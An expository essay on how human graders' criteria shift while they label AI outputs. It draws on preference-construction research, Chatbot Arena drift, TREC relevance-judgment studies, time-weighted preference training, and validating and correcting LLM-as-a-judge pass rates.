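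His best-known evidence comes from gambling experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, first published in 1971. People chose between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone with a fixed ranking of the two would not do both. The usual explanation is that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when naming a price, and to the chance of winning when choosing.

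P5 and P9 disagreed over whether "#Nike" should yield "Nike". They seem to have constructed their preferences, because they probably had no opinion about it until they saw an output where it mattered. One output would be enough to bring out a preference they already had, but if they made up their preferences on the spot, a different output or a different way of asking might have led each of them to the opposite answer.

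Managers who start with the same vague idea of good service could therefore end up with different standards depending on whether they mark replies good or bad, pick the better of two or list criteria. None of these methods would necessarily be more accurate than the others, because each would have helped to create the standard it measures.

Constructed preferences aren't arbitrary. Someone who has never thought about refund promises may construct her view from things she already cares about, such as not misleading customers. The order in which she sees the replies should then affect her judgment less than it would if she were choosing between two fonts.

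### Which causes can the evidence tell apart?

The four explanations lead to different predictions, which the table sets out for the manager and for two graders who start with the same tastes.

| Explanation | If she regrades her early outputs | If two graders read different outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen case | She changes the labels that the new criterion affects | Their lists differ until each sees the other's cases |
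| Recognition before the rule | She keeps her labels and explains them better | Their wording differs, but their labels mostly agree |
| Adaptation to what she has seen | She changes borderline labels, mostly in one direction | The one who read better outputs is stricter |
| Constructed preference | She may change labels either way, depending on how someone asks | They may settle on different standards and defend both |

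No study of AI grading has collected the data to fill in this table. The EvalGen study gives good evidence that unforeseen cases change criteria, because people named the fault that had prompted the new criterion. It can't separate recognition from construction, because nobody measured what participants preferred before the session. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* randomized the order of the AI answers to guard against bias. Comparing the criteria of people who saw different orders would help separate the two, since order should matter more for a preference that people are still constructing.

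Chatbot Arena provides the best evidence on adaptation. Chen and colleagues found that voters did not become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. That fits Helson's idea of a reference built up over long experience, which one more good answer would barely change. Verdicts on unchanged pairs were harsher in months when the average model on the site was stronger, by about 7 percentage points for every 100 rating points. But average strength rose almost in a straight line over time, so these results don't show that better models raised the reference. Anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit equally well.

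The arrival of individual models doesn't settle the matter either. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 5 percentage points when one version of GPT-4o first appeared on the site in May 2024, but fell by 1.3 when a new GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which people use either stronger or weaker AI for a while and then rate the same saved answers. This would isolate the effect of adaptation, which voting logs cannot do.

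Standards don't always rise, either. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labor market where average feedback scores climbed sharply without a matching rise in quality. Clients there had other reasons to be generous, perhaps including not wanting to harm a freelancer's prospects, and this social pressure seems to have outweighed any adaptation.

Arena's votes also can't distinguish a higher threshold from closer reading. The signal detection measures that Lyu and colleagues used could do so if a grader labeled replies with known flaws mixed with sound ones. Let H be the share of flawed replies she rejects and A the share of sound replies she rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, with z(0.5) = 0. Then:

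d′ = z(H) − z(A)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(A))

The first figure, d′, measures how well she tells flawed replies from sound ones, and the second, c, measures how reluctant she is to reject a reply.

Suppose that in January a grader rejects 60 per cent of the flawed replies and 10 per cent of the sound ones, so d′ is 1.53 and c is 0.51. By June she rejects 80 per cent of the flawed ones. If she also rejects 25 per cent of the sound ones, d′ is almost unchanged at 1.52 but c has fallen to −0.08, so she has become more willing to reject any reply. If she still rejects only 10 per cent of the sound ones, d′ has risen to 2.12, which means she is finding flaws she used to miss. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, d′ stayed about the same while c moved, so people could tell the colours apart as well as before and only the boundary of "blue" had shifted.

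### The case for revising

The obvious argument for letting criteria change is that a person learns what she cares about by looking at cases. A rule she writes before reading any outputs is a prediction about what will matter, and some of her predictions will be wrong. For instance, if the manager had kept her first idea of a useful answer, she would have gone on rejecting replies that asked for a missing order number.

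Shankar and colleagues defend revision by comparing graders to courts, where criteria are never fully settled because new cases keep arriving. In a 1964 obscenity case, US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart declined to define the material at issue but wrote that he knew it when he saw it. Shankar and colleagues quote a later essay about that phrase by the law scholar Paul Gewirtz. Gewirtz acknowledges that such a judgment can look like "a non-rational, intuitive gut reaction", but he denies that subjectivity has to be irrational. He thinks there are good reasons to accept imperfection in a judge, who should be able to say of a ruling that "it's a start, and I'll keep thinking."

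Gewirtz gives a good reason not to demand a complete list of criteria before anyone starts grading, but a weaker reason to trust each revision. Stewart was confident of his verdict but lacked a definition, like the manager who knows that a reply is bad before she can explain why. P2 and P8, however, had a clear rule and a verdict that followed from it, and then wanted to change both.

Courts also have safeguards that graders lack. Judges usually have to publish reasons, follow earlier rulings and face possible appeal, and they hear cases from many different parties. A grader works alone and gives a thumbs-down without having to explain it. The outputs may also all come from one system, so the grader could end up fitting the criteria to that system.

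Whether a standard should change also depends on its purpose. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. The manager's criterion that facts must match the shop's policy is like the definition of assault and should stay the same however good the replies become. Tone is more like ripeness. If every other shop now sends customers warmer emails, a reply that seemed polite last year may seem curt to them, and Chen and colleagues accept that a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that change.

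### The case for committing in advance

The main objection is that people who write criteria after seeing outputs can mistake what the system does for what it should do. The clearest examples come from the language models in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. After reading the nutrition answers, one model required them to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar. A dietitian who had read the same answers added a criterion that they shouldn't use the term at all.

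Similarly, a math teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, while a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the next steps. The teacher and the dietitian judged the answers by what a student or a client needs. The models may have had little besides the answers to base their criteria on, and much the same could be true of a person who is unsure of her criteria.

The other danger is bias, which can enter when people know whose work they are grading. *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) reports three hiring experiments in which people assessed applicants for jobs associated with one sex. The applicant for police chief, for example, was either a man or a woman, and either streetwise or well educated.

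People changed their idea of what the job required to match whatever strengths the applicant of the preferred sex happened to have. They didn't think that the men and women had different strengths. The discrimination disappeared when people committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

Someone comparing AI systems could do the same thing without noticing. Suppose a developer has spent a month on a system that writes short replies, and a competitor's system writes long ones. After reading the replies side by side, the developer concludes that customers value brevity most. If the lengths had been reversed, the developer might have decided that thoroughness was more important. Either criterion is easy to defend, so the bias is hard to spot from the list of criteria alone.

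The evidence from hiring is less secure than this result suggests. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions* repeated an experiment from a 2007 follow-up by Uhlmann and Cohen, in which men with strongly stereotyped beliefs favored male applicants after the researchers primed them to think of themselves as objective. The repeat, with male university students in Japan, found no significant effects. One null result from another country can't overturn the 2005 finding, and the experiment tested the influence of feeling objective, not the benefit of committing to criteria. But it gives some reason to doubt that effects of this kind are dependable.

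*Creative destruction in science*, by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues including Uhlmann, also revisited earlier work on how people rationalize gender discrimination. The project used tests planned in advance to compare four theories. People may want to discriminate and look for an excuse, they may see what their stereotypes lead them to expect, liberal beliefs may motivate their choices, or they may be savvy about such studies and so could guess the purpose and adjust their answers. A finding open to so many explanations works better as a demonstration of how people can bend criteria to fit a favorite than as an estimate of how often they do it.

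The 2005 remedy depended on people committing to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex. It doesn't require them to write criteria before seeing any work. The equivalent for AI outputs is to hide which system wrote them until the grader commits to her criteria. She could read as many outputs as she liked and revise her criteria before committing. This would guard against favoritism while letting her learn from unforeseen cases.

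Hiding the system's name from the grader would not guard against adaptation. If all the outputs come from one system, her standard can still settle around what that system typically produces.

### From "all" to "most", read both ways

P2 and P8 may have been learning when they relaxed their proper-noun criterion from "all" to "most". The prompt specified well-known entities that appear in a source like Wikipedia. It did not mention proper nouns, which participants seem to have used as a rough substitute. But Wikipedia also has articles on common nouns such as basketball and climate change, so a list that included one of these could satisfy the prompt. Seeing such outputs would be a good reason to drop "all".

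Learning that the substitute was too strict would be a weaker reason to adopt "most", which also allows a list such as Nike, Serena Williams and "shoes". A more natural replacement would be a rule that each entity must have its own encyclopedia article.

The participants may instead have adjusted their criteria to suit the system. Shankar and colleagues describe them as reinterpreting criteria "to better fit the LLM's behavior". Outputs that broke the rule were presumably common, and both Helson's theory and Levari and colleagues' experiments predict that people become more tolerant of a fault when they see it often.

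Changing the criterion from "all" to "most" can make a system look much better when it hasn't improved. Suppose each output has three entities, and each entity has an 80 per cent chance of being a proper noun, independently of the others. About 51 per cent of outputs would meet the "all" criterion and about 90 per cent would meet "most".

EvalGen's thumbs-up or thumbs-down grading may also explain the change, because a list with one weak entity got the same grade as a list with three. P3 complained that real failures lie on a spectrum. P2 and P8 may have chosen "most" because it was the closest they could get to recording that one stray noun is a small fault. With a five-point scale, they might have kept "all" as the ideal and taken off a point for each lapse, in which case their standard hadn't changed.

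### Telling learning from accommodation

The best check is to have the grader apply her new criterion to another system's outputs without knowing their source. P2 could label a mixture of lists from the original model and from one that almost always returns proper nouns. If P2 still accepts a list with one common noun among perfect ones, "most" probably reflects a real preference. If P2 rejects it, the criterion was an allowance for the original model's limitations.

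A rejection would need careful interpretation, because seeing the better lists could have raised P2's reference level. It would show that the standard depends on the other outputs the grader sees, but not which set of outputs gives the right standard. A stronger design would also show a second grader the same lists mixed with worse ones. If both graders keep a criterion, it is unlikely to be a result of which other outputs they saw.

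Hiding the source keeps loyalty to a system from affecting the grades but doesn't measure its effect. To do that, a researcher could take forty similar lists and tell the grader, at random, that half came from the system the grader has been developing and half from a competitor's. If the grader accepts 15 of the 20 labeled as her own system's and 9 of the 20 labeled as the competitor's, loyalty is a likely explanation, although a gap at least that large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in ten. A convincing test needs more lists, and the researcher must explain the deception afterwards.

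It also helps to ask for the reason behind a change and check whether it concerns the customer or only the system. "Customers without an order number can't get a better answer than a request for it" is about the customer, and it would have been true before the system existed. "It always does that" is only about the system. A colleague who hasn't read the outputs can judge whether the reason holds, ideally after seeing one example, since they could otherwise miss the unforeseen case that made the old criterion wrong. This check can fail because people are good at finding respectable reasons, as the participants in the hiring experiments apparently were.

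For some criteria, the best evidence comes from outside the grader. The manager could collect the replies that pass her new criterion but would have failed the old one, and check whether those customers wrote back with the same question more often than others did. If they did, the new criterion is passing replies with a fault that the old one caught. Outcomes like this take time to appear and reflect only some of what she cares about. For example, a customer may not write back after a reply that blames them.

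## Can human labels still serve as fixed ground truth?

Suppose the support manager labels 200 replies and loosens one criterion after the first 100. The new criterion would change 30 of the 200 replies from bad to good. If those 30 are spread evenly across the batch, she marked 15 of them bad before the change. A judge that applied her new criterion perfectly would disagree with her on those 15 and agree on the other 185, for a score of 92.5 per cent.

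The developer would probably blame the judge for the missing 7.5 points, even though the judge grades exactly as the manager does now. A judge that applied her old criterion perfectly would disagree with her on the 15 affected replies in the second half, so it would also score 92.5 per cent. The developer can't tell from these 200 labels which of the two judges to use.

Labels made under an older criterion don't reliably show how many replies are good, but they are often a reasonable guide to which of two systems is better, provided the gap is wide and the new criterion doesn't help one system much more than the other.

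### When more graders help

The usual advice for unreliable labels is to ask more people and take the majority. Shankar and colleagues mention this as a possible remedy for the inconsistent grading they saw. If graders share a standard and each independently gets 80 per cent of the labels right, the majority of three graders is right about 90 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 94 per cent.

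A majority vote improves the labels only if the graders make their mistakes on different replies. If three managers read the same 200 replies in the same order and all loosen the criterion after the hundredth, they will all mark the same 15 replies bad. The majority label will be outdated too, and adding a hundred more managers who do the same wouldn't change it. Their close agreement would also make the labels look more trustworthy than they are.

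Giving each manager the replies in a different order does not reliably prevent outdated majority labels. Each of the 30 affected replies then has an even chance of reaching a given manager before she changes her mind, so on average the majority label of the three managers is still outdated for 15 of the 30. If the managers had changed their minds after 50 replies, voting would cut the average number of outdated labels from 7.5 to 4.7, but if they had changed their minds after 150, it would raise the average from 22.5 to 25.3.

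However, the problem becomes visible when the managers grade the replies in different orders. If the change comes halfway, the three managers will disagree on about three-quarters of the affected replies, and a developer can look at those replies and ask why.

Graders' standards often seem to shift in the same direction. On Chatbot Arena, returning voters and newcomers both became harsher, and the dietitians and teachers who read the same three answers ended up with more similar criteria. The shared shift may be small over a few weeks, since majority verdicts in the hate speech experiment mostly stayed the same. But a developer can't assume that a bigger panel will have a steadier standard.

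### What search engine researchers found

Researchers who build search engines have long had to ask whether an evaluation would give the same results with different labels. They score search systems on *test collections*, which consist of a fixed set of documents, a list of search topics, and labels recording which documents are relevant to each topic. Each system's score depends on how well it finds the relevant documents. People often disagree about relevance, so another assessor's labels might have led to a different ranking of the systems.

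Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested this on collections from TREC, a series of search evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For each topic in one collection, she had three independent sets of labels, one from the topic's main assessor and two from others. According to NIST, 14 assessors took part. She ranked the search systems using different combinations of the labels, then compared the rankings with *Kendall's tau*:

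τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Ten systems form 45 pairs. If two rankings put two of the pairs in opposite orders, τ is (43 − 2) / 45, or about 0.91. Identical rankings give 1, and a completely reversed ranking gives −1.

NIST reports an average τ of 0.938 for her experiment, which means that changing the assessors reversed the order of only about 3 per cent of the system pairs. The result was similar with other topics, other ways of scoring and other types of assessor.

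Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, accepts that relevance judgments vary between assessors and over time for the same assessor. She argues that this matters only if it changes which system does better, but she also concedes that a system's absolute score isn't meaningful because it changes with the assessor. Comparing systems is enough for a researcher choosing between two search methods, but it is less helpful to a shop that wants to know whether 95 per cent of its replies are good enough to send.

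### Does the result still hold?

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a newer collection, TREC Deep Learning 2019. Its 43 queries come from Bing's search logs, with no explanation of what the searcher wanted. Its assessors graded short passages on a four-point scale, while Voorhees's assessors only marked documents relevant or not. For the new study, eight academics who work on search regraded the passages, with two people grading each query.

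The new assessors often disagreed with the original ones. Cohen's kappa was between 0.11 and 0.19 on the four-point scale, and about 0.3 when the researchers reduced the grades to relevant and not relevant. People disagreed partly because they read the queries differently. For a query about types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, in people with cerebral palsy, one academic imagined someone who has a sibling with cerebral palsy and wants to know what to expect. Another rejected nearly every passage because they imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and wanted only specific types.

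The ranking of the systems still changed little. The average τ between the old and new rankings was 0.88 with only the new labels and 0.90 with random mixtures of new and original labels. Parry and colleagues list Voorhees's result as 0.89, lower than NIST's figure, but either figure supports her conclusion. Most systems' absolute scores fell under the new labels, which also fits her view that only comparisons between systems are reliable.

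Systems based on large language models, or trained to imitate them, were the main exception. Some systems that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of an older keyword search dropped significantly in the ranking, while another, RankZephyr, often rose. Traditional keyword systems barely moved. Two rankings of dozens of systems can therefore have a τ of 0.9 even if a few systems change position a lot, and a developer may be choosing between those few.

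Parry and colleagues worry that researchers have reused this collection so often that newer systems have adapted to one group's idea of relevance. To find out how high a score can go before it is suspicious, they scored their own academics against the original labels as if the academics were search systems. The academics' best combined score was 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the most relevant passages in the first ten results, and the best search systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. Parry and colleagues suggest that a system scoring well above 0.81 may have learned the original assessors' quirks, and that the collection may be close to its "expiration date".

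The limit is rough, because the margin of error around 0.81 is about 0.05, but the same reasoning applies to the manager's 200 labels. A judge that grades by her new criterion can't score above 92.5 per cent, so a judge that scores 97 per cent must be reproducing some of her outdated labels.

These studies replaced one person's labels with another's, which is different from one person changing her standard. One assessor may be strict about a medical query and another lenient about an airport query, so their differences partly cancel across dozens of topics. But a manager who changes a criterion applies the change to every reply she grades afterwards.

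### The same assessors, early and late

Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, compared assessors with themselves. Many TREC collections contain near-duplicate documents, which an assessor should label the same way, and the TREC files record the order in which assessors saw them. Among pairs of duplicates in which the assessor had marked at least one relevant, assessors labelled the two documents differently in 15 to 19 per cent of pairs when choosing between relevant and not relevant, and in up to 24 per cent when they had three grades.

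The contradictory pairs were further apart than the consistent ones. In the largest collection, the average gap was 213 documents, compared with 131 for consistent pairs. Scholer and colleagues think the assessors either forgot their criteria or gradually changed them. Assessors were more consistent when they had seen a similar document in between, which probably reminded them of their earlier decision, as the named groups do in structured labeling.

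The researchers then split each topic's relevant documents into those the assessor judged early and those judged late, and ranked the search systems using each half. Across eight years of TREC, τ between the two rankings was only 0.40 to 0.70, so 15 to 30 per cent of system pairs were in the opposite order. Three to eight of the top ten systems in the early ranking were also in the top ten in the late one.

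Smaller sets of labels give noisier rankings, so the researchers also split the labels at random for comparison. For the 2006 collection, τ was between 0.76 and 0.95 for random halves and 0.61 for the early and late halves. In six of the eight years, the early and late rankings differed far more than chance would explain.

This is weak evidence against Voorhees because the two halves contained different documents. TREC sorts the documents by identification number, which groups news stories by source, so assessors read Associated Press stories early and *Los Angeles Times* stories late. A system that was better at finding Associated Press stories would do better on the early labels even if the assessors' standards never changed. Scholer and colleagues acknowledge this. Their ranking result is still a good reason not to compare systems using only the first or last part of a set of labels. Having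 the assessors judge the early documents again at the end would be a better test of whether drift reorders systems.

### A ranking that flips

A change of standard can reverse a ranking when it affects one system more than another. Suppose the manager labels 100 replies from each of two systems and finds 40 good replies from A and 38 from B. She then decides to accept replies that ask for a missing order number. B does this more often, so its total rises to 50 while A's rises to only 45.

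In general, B overtakes A if its gain exceeds A's by more than A's old lead. Here B gained 7 points more than A, which had led by 2. The developer can use this rule to work out a rough safety margin. If a loosened criterion changes at most 15 per cent of either system's labels, a lead of more than 15 points can't flip. If labels can change in both directions, the lead has to be more than 30 points.

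Neither lead in this example is reliable, because with 100 replies from each system, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 2 or 5 points. With 1,000 replies from each and the same percentages, B's new lead would be statistically significant but A's old lead still wouldn't. Many rankings that flip under a new standard were probably too close to trust under the old one.

Even a moving threshold can reverse a ranking, although it doesn't change the order of individual replies. Suppose every reply from A deserves 6 out of 10, while half of B's deserve 4 and half deserve 9. With a threshold of 5, the manager accepts all of A's replies and half of B's. With a threshold of 7, she accepts none of A's but still half of B's. The stable relative verdicts on Chatbot Arena therefore don't guarantee a stable ranking by share of good labels.

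The table sets out which conclusions from early labels are likely to survive.

| Conclusion from the early labels | If the manager's standard has changed |
|---|---|
| 40 per cent of A's replies are good | Probably wrong, because nearly any change of standard alters the share |
| A is slightly better than B | Unsafe, because a small difference in how the change affects them can reverse it |
| A is much better than B | Usually safe, unless the change concerns something A does far more often |
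| A improved between January and June | Unsafe if she graded the two batches under different standards |
| 12 of B's replies ask for an order number | Safe, because it doesn't depend on whether asking is good |

### Training a model on shifting preferences

Developers also use human labels to train models. A common method is to have people compare two answers to the same prompt, then train the model to write answers more like the ones they preferred. Many of these methods rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each answer a to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, a). The chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b is:

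P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent.

The hidden score doesn't depend on the date. If people preferred long answers last year and prefer short ones now, the training method treats the contradiction as noise and gives both years equal weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, instead let the score change over time and give older comparisons less weight. Their method, NS-DPO, adapts a popular training method called direct preference optimization (DPO). A comparison from time step t gets the weight

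weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, the newest comparisons have a weight of 1, those ten steps older have about 0.60, and those fifty steps older have about 0.08.

Suppose a developer collects the same number of comparisons in each of 100 steps, and people's preferences change after step 80. Only 20 per cent of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, so a model that learns equally from all of them will mostly learn the old ones. If each step's comparisons instead get γ = 0.95 times the weight of the next step's, the new comparisons have about 65 per cent of the total weight.

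Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on a small version of Llama 2, an older Meta model, using datasets in which they controlled how preferences changed. In one, a scoring program chose the preferred answers up to a certain time step, and a different program chose them from then on. When the change came late and reversed most of the preferences, NS-DPO beat DPO at predicting the current preferences by as much as 20 per cent. It also did better when preferences changed gradually, and equally well when they didn't change. Adding the time step to each prompt didn't help much.

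These experiments show that discounting old comparisons works when preferences have reversed. But the reversals didn't come from people changing their minds, and they were far larger than any that researchers have seen in graders. Voters on Chatbot Arena, by contrast, kept picking the stronger model at the same rate throughout 2024. Son and colleagues say the two methods performed about the same when the shift reversed 70 per cent of the preferences or fewer, though on one dataset discounting helped at 70 per cent if the change came late. In one experiment, the researchers also used the date of the change to set γ, which a developer usually wouldn't know.

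Age is also a crude way to find outdated labels. After the manager loosens her criterion, 85 of her first 100 labels are still correct under the new one, but discounting by age reduces the weight of all 100. Relabeling the affected replies would be more precise if she can find them. Discounting makes more sense when a dataset is too big for that, or when its graders have left.

Son and colleagues also assume that people's current preferences matter most. This is reasonable if the graders have learned something, but if they have only got used to a poor system, the method will train the next model to meet their lowered standard.

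### Is there a true label to find?

How a developer should treat old labels depends partly on what a label is. One view is that each reply is good or bad whatever the manager thinks, and her labels are noisy measurements of that fact. This is clearly right for some criteria, since a reply that gives the wrong return period is wrong even if she misses the error. The view also explains why a slip is a mistake and why majority voting often helps. Scholer and colleagues take much the same approach when they call contradictory labels on duplicate documents "errors" and suggest that test collections could leave out topics with many of them.

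The main objection to treating label changes as noise is that noise shouldn't lean in one direction, but the changes did for six of the nine experts who regraded web pages. Relying on a single authority doesn't fully solve this. In one TREC exercise modeled on lawsuits, a "topic authority" decided which documents were relevant, and researchers could measure everyone else's mistakes against those decisions. Scholer and colleagues point out that the authority's own idea of relevance probably changed too.

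There could still be a fixed true label for each reply, namely the one the manager would give after reading every reply and thinking carefully. Her early labels would then be inaccurate measures of a standard she hadn't yet worked out. This is a good argument, but it assumes that she would reach the same standard whatever order she read the replies in. If people construct their preferences as they go, a different order could lead her to a different standard. Nobody has tested whether this happens when people grade AI outputs.

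On a more modest view, a label records what one person thought of one output on one date. Chen and colleagues take this view of absolute verdicts. They say that a "both are bad" vote from 2023 doesn't mean the same as one from 2024, and recommend that evaluation platforms date such verdicts and adjust them using frozen references. Old labels are then still accurate, but they need adjusting before anyone compares them with new ones. The manager doesn't have to call her early labels wrong, only decide which standard she needs. To judge whether a customer's complaint in January was fair, the January standard may be the right one.

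But conversion works only if the new standard affects all outputs about equally. No single adjustment can correct the scores of both systems A and B, because the new criterion adds 5 good replies to one and 12 to the other. A label's date may also not show which standard was used if the manager changes her criteria twice in a morning without noticing. Saving the written criteria with each label would help, but people can interpret the same words differently. Parry and colleagues had annotators regrade three queries using written descriptions of what the searcher wanted, and concluded that the ambiguity of the query mattered most for agreement.

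Shankar and colleagues ask whether it is a mistake to assume that a set of correct labels exists which "we merely need to elicit", and whether checking an AI judge is "only ever a work-in-progress". Their best argument is that criteria depend on the outputs people see, so a new model or prompt can change what counts as good. They mention a method for adjusting AI judges to match human preferences that needs a large set of expert labels with criteria settled in advance. If criteria don't settle, this method will adjust the judge to a standard the experts may no longer hold.

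This argument is convincing for criteria that people form in response to outputs, such as whether "#Nike" should yield "Nike", because somebody has to decide that and the label records the decision. It is much less convincing for labels in general. In the manager's batch of 200, 170 replies get the same label under either criterion. She would also presumably say she was wrong to reject replies that asked for a missing order number, which is hard to make sense of if no standard is better than another.

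For most purposes, it seems best to treat labels as records of judgments made at a particular time. Developers can do this without settling whether a perfect standard exists, and they can still treat a wrong return period as a plain mistake. But they can no longer quote an accuracy figure without saying which version of the criteria it refers to.

### Do criteria ever settle?

If the manager's criteria eventually stopped changing, she could throw away or regrade her early labels and treat the rest as fixed. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria settle, because people adapt them to the outputs. That reason applies less well once the system stops changing, since the manager might then run out of new things to adapt to.

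She would still run out of new criteria slowly. A fault that appears in one reply in 20 has a 36 per cent chance of being absent from the first 20 replies, but less than a 1 per cent chance of being absent from the first 100. A fault that appears in one reply in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the first 100. New criteria should therefore become rarer as she reads, and the later ones should affect fewer replies. By this reasoning, her criteria could settle well enough for most purposes without being complete.

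The existing studies can't confirm this. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that the EvalGen participants didn't have time to revise their criteria many times or use them on a live product. One participant, P9, asked how to maintain such checks over time and whether that would mean repeating the whole process. The web page experts labeled only twice, so we can't tell whether their standards were still changing or had changed once and stopped. The Sumerian myth expert kept changing labels over three rounds, but that is one person doing an unusual task.

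Chatbot Arena has the longest record, and its drift had not slowed by 2024, when "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, slightly faster than over the whole period. But Arena's visitors kept meeting new and better models, so a manager who uses one system is more like the students who saw a steady mix of blue and purple dots. Those students' idea of blue didn't change, which suggests that a threshold can hold steady when the outputs do, but people don't discover new criteria by judging dots.

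Researchers could use existing TREC data to test whether assessors' standards settle as they work. The files record the order of the assessors' labels, so researchers could compare duplicates an assessor saw early with duplicates the same assessor saw near the end, keeping the distance between copies the same. If standards settle, assessors should contradict themselves less often near the end. Scholer and colleagues measured how far apart the duplicates were, but not whether contradictions became rarer as assessors went on.

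## What happens to a judge prompt validated against early labels?

The judge keeps applying the old standard after the person who set it changes her mind. Its verdicts stay the same, so neither its pass rate nor its recorded validation score shows that anything is wrong. The usual statistical correction for a judge's mistakes doesn't help, because it relies on the same early labels. The harm depends on the criterion. A check on length or format usually stays accurate, but a judge of whether replies are helpful can end up rejecting a third of the good ones.

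### One judge, two scores

Suppose the manager labels all 200 replies before she decides to accept the ones that ask for a missing order number. She marks 80 good and 120 bad. The developer's judge passes 72 of the 80 good replies and rejects 108 of the 120 bad ones, so it matches her labels on 90 per cent. The developer then lets the judge grade thousands of replies that the manager will never read.

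When she changes the criterion, 30 of the 120 bad replies become good, but the judge had passed only 3 of them. Against the new labels, it passes 75 of the 110 good replies (68 per cent) and still rejects 81 of the 90 bad ones (90 per cent). It agrees with her on 156 of the 200 replies (78 per cent), and Cohen's kappa falls from 0.79 to 0.57.

Nobody sees these figures unless the developer relabels the replies. Her records still show 90 per cent, and the judge's pass rate doesn't change because it passes the same 84 replies as before.

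A stricter criterion causes a different problem. Suppose she had instead added the rule against promising refund dates, and 20 of the 80 good replies became bad. The judge's prompt doesn't mention refund promises, and the judge had passed 18 of those 20.

| | Old criterion | After loosening | After tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies the manager calls good | 80 | 110 | 60 |
| Good replies that the judge passes | 90% | 68% | 90% |
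| Bad replies that the judge rejects | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| Agreement with the manager | 90% | 78% | 82% |
| Judge's pass rate | 42% | 42% | 42% |

If the manager loosens a criterion, the judge rejects more replies that she now considers good, and if she tightens one, it passes more replies that she now considers bad. A developer can find out which way her standard has moved by having her relabel a sample and counting the two kinds of error separately. Overall agreement doesn't show the direction because it falls in both cases.

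### When the judge decides what customers see

Many judges do more than score outputs. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges at Netflix that check the short texts telling subscribers why the service recommends a title. If a judge rejects a text, the system sends the judge's reason to the model that wrote the text, and the model tries again. After three failed rewrites, the system drops the text.

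In the shop, when an outdated judge in this role rejected a reply for asking for an order number, it would send the reply back with the comment that the reply leaves out where the parcel is. The model would probably rewrite the reply to give the usual delivery times, which the manager now finds evasive. She would see fewer of the replies she now prefers and more of the ones she now dislikes, and she might blame the model.

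Kong and colleagues consider it worse to show a bad text than to drop a good one, so when they tune a judge, they give its success at rejecting bad texts three times the weight of its success at passing good ones. This is sensible for a feature that Netflix can leave blank, but it makes a loosened criterion easier to overlook. The judge then rejects texts that now count as good, which is the mistake that matters less to the developers. The same weighting would suit customer support less well, because a customer who has written about a lost parcel needs a reply.

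When the share of texts that pass at the first attempt falls and stays low, Netflix takes it as a sign that the writing model has got worse, not that the judge has drifted. This kind of alarm can't detect criteria drift in the manager, because the share of replies that pass doesn't change when she changes her mind. Netflix also keeps collecting human ratings to check the judges.

Netflix's benchmark had about 900 labeled texts when the online tests began, including some that a language model wrote to fall near the boundary of a criterion. Such borderline examples are useful for tuning a judge because they show where it makes mistakes. But their labels are also the ones that change when a grader moves her acceptance threshold, so a small move can make many labels outdated at once.

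### Correcting the pass rate for the judge's mistakes

A developer often wants to know what share of all replies are good. The judge's pass rate is a biased estimate of that share because the judge passes some bad replies and rejects some good ones. Screening tests for disease have the same problem, and W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen published a correction for it in 1978.

The correction uses two figures from the validation. *Pass accuracy* is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, which statisticians call sensitivity. *Rejection accuracy* is the share of bad outputs that it rejects, or specificity. The outputs that the judge passes are a mixture of good ones it got right and bad ones it got wrong:

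observed rate = true rate × pass accuracy + (1 − true rate) × (1 − rejection accuracy)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + rejection accuracy − 1) / (pass accuracy + rejection accuracy − 1)

The shop's judge passes 42 per cent of replies. On the early labels, its accuracy was 90 per cent for both good replies and bad ones. The corrected pass rate is (0.42 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.8, or 40 per cent, which matches the share the manager marked good.

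Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this correction to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and add a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels. They tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini judging six models. They measured the judge's errors on a tenth of the human votes, and the correction brought the estimated win rates of all six models closer to the rates in the remaining votes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it for estimating a model's failure rate.

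The correction can matter a lot when what the judge is counting is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a GPT-5.4 judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge's pass accuracy was 87.1 per cent and its rejection accuracy 96.8 per cent, so the correction lowers an observed rate of 5 per cent to about 2 per cent but leaves an observed rate of 20 per cent at about 20.

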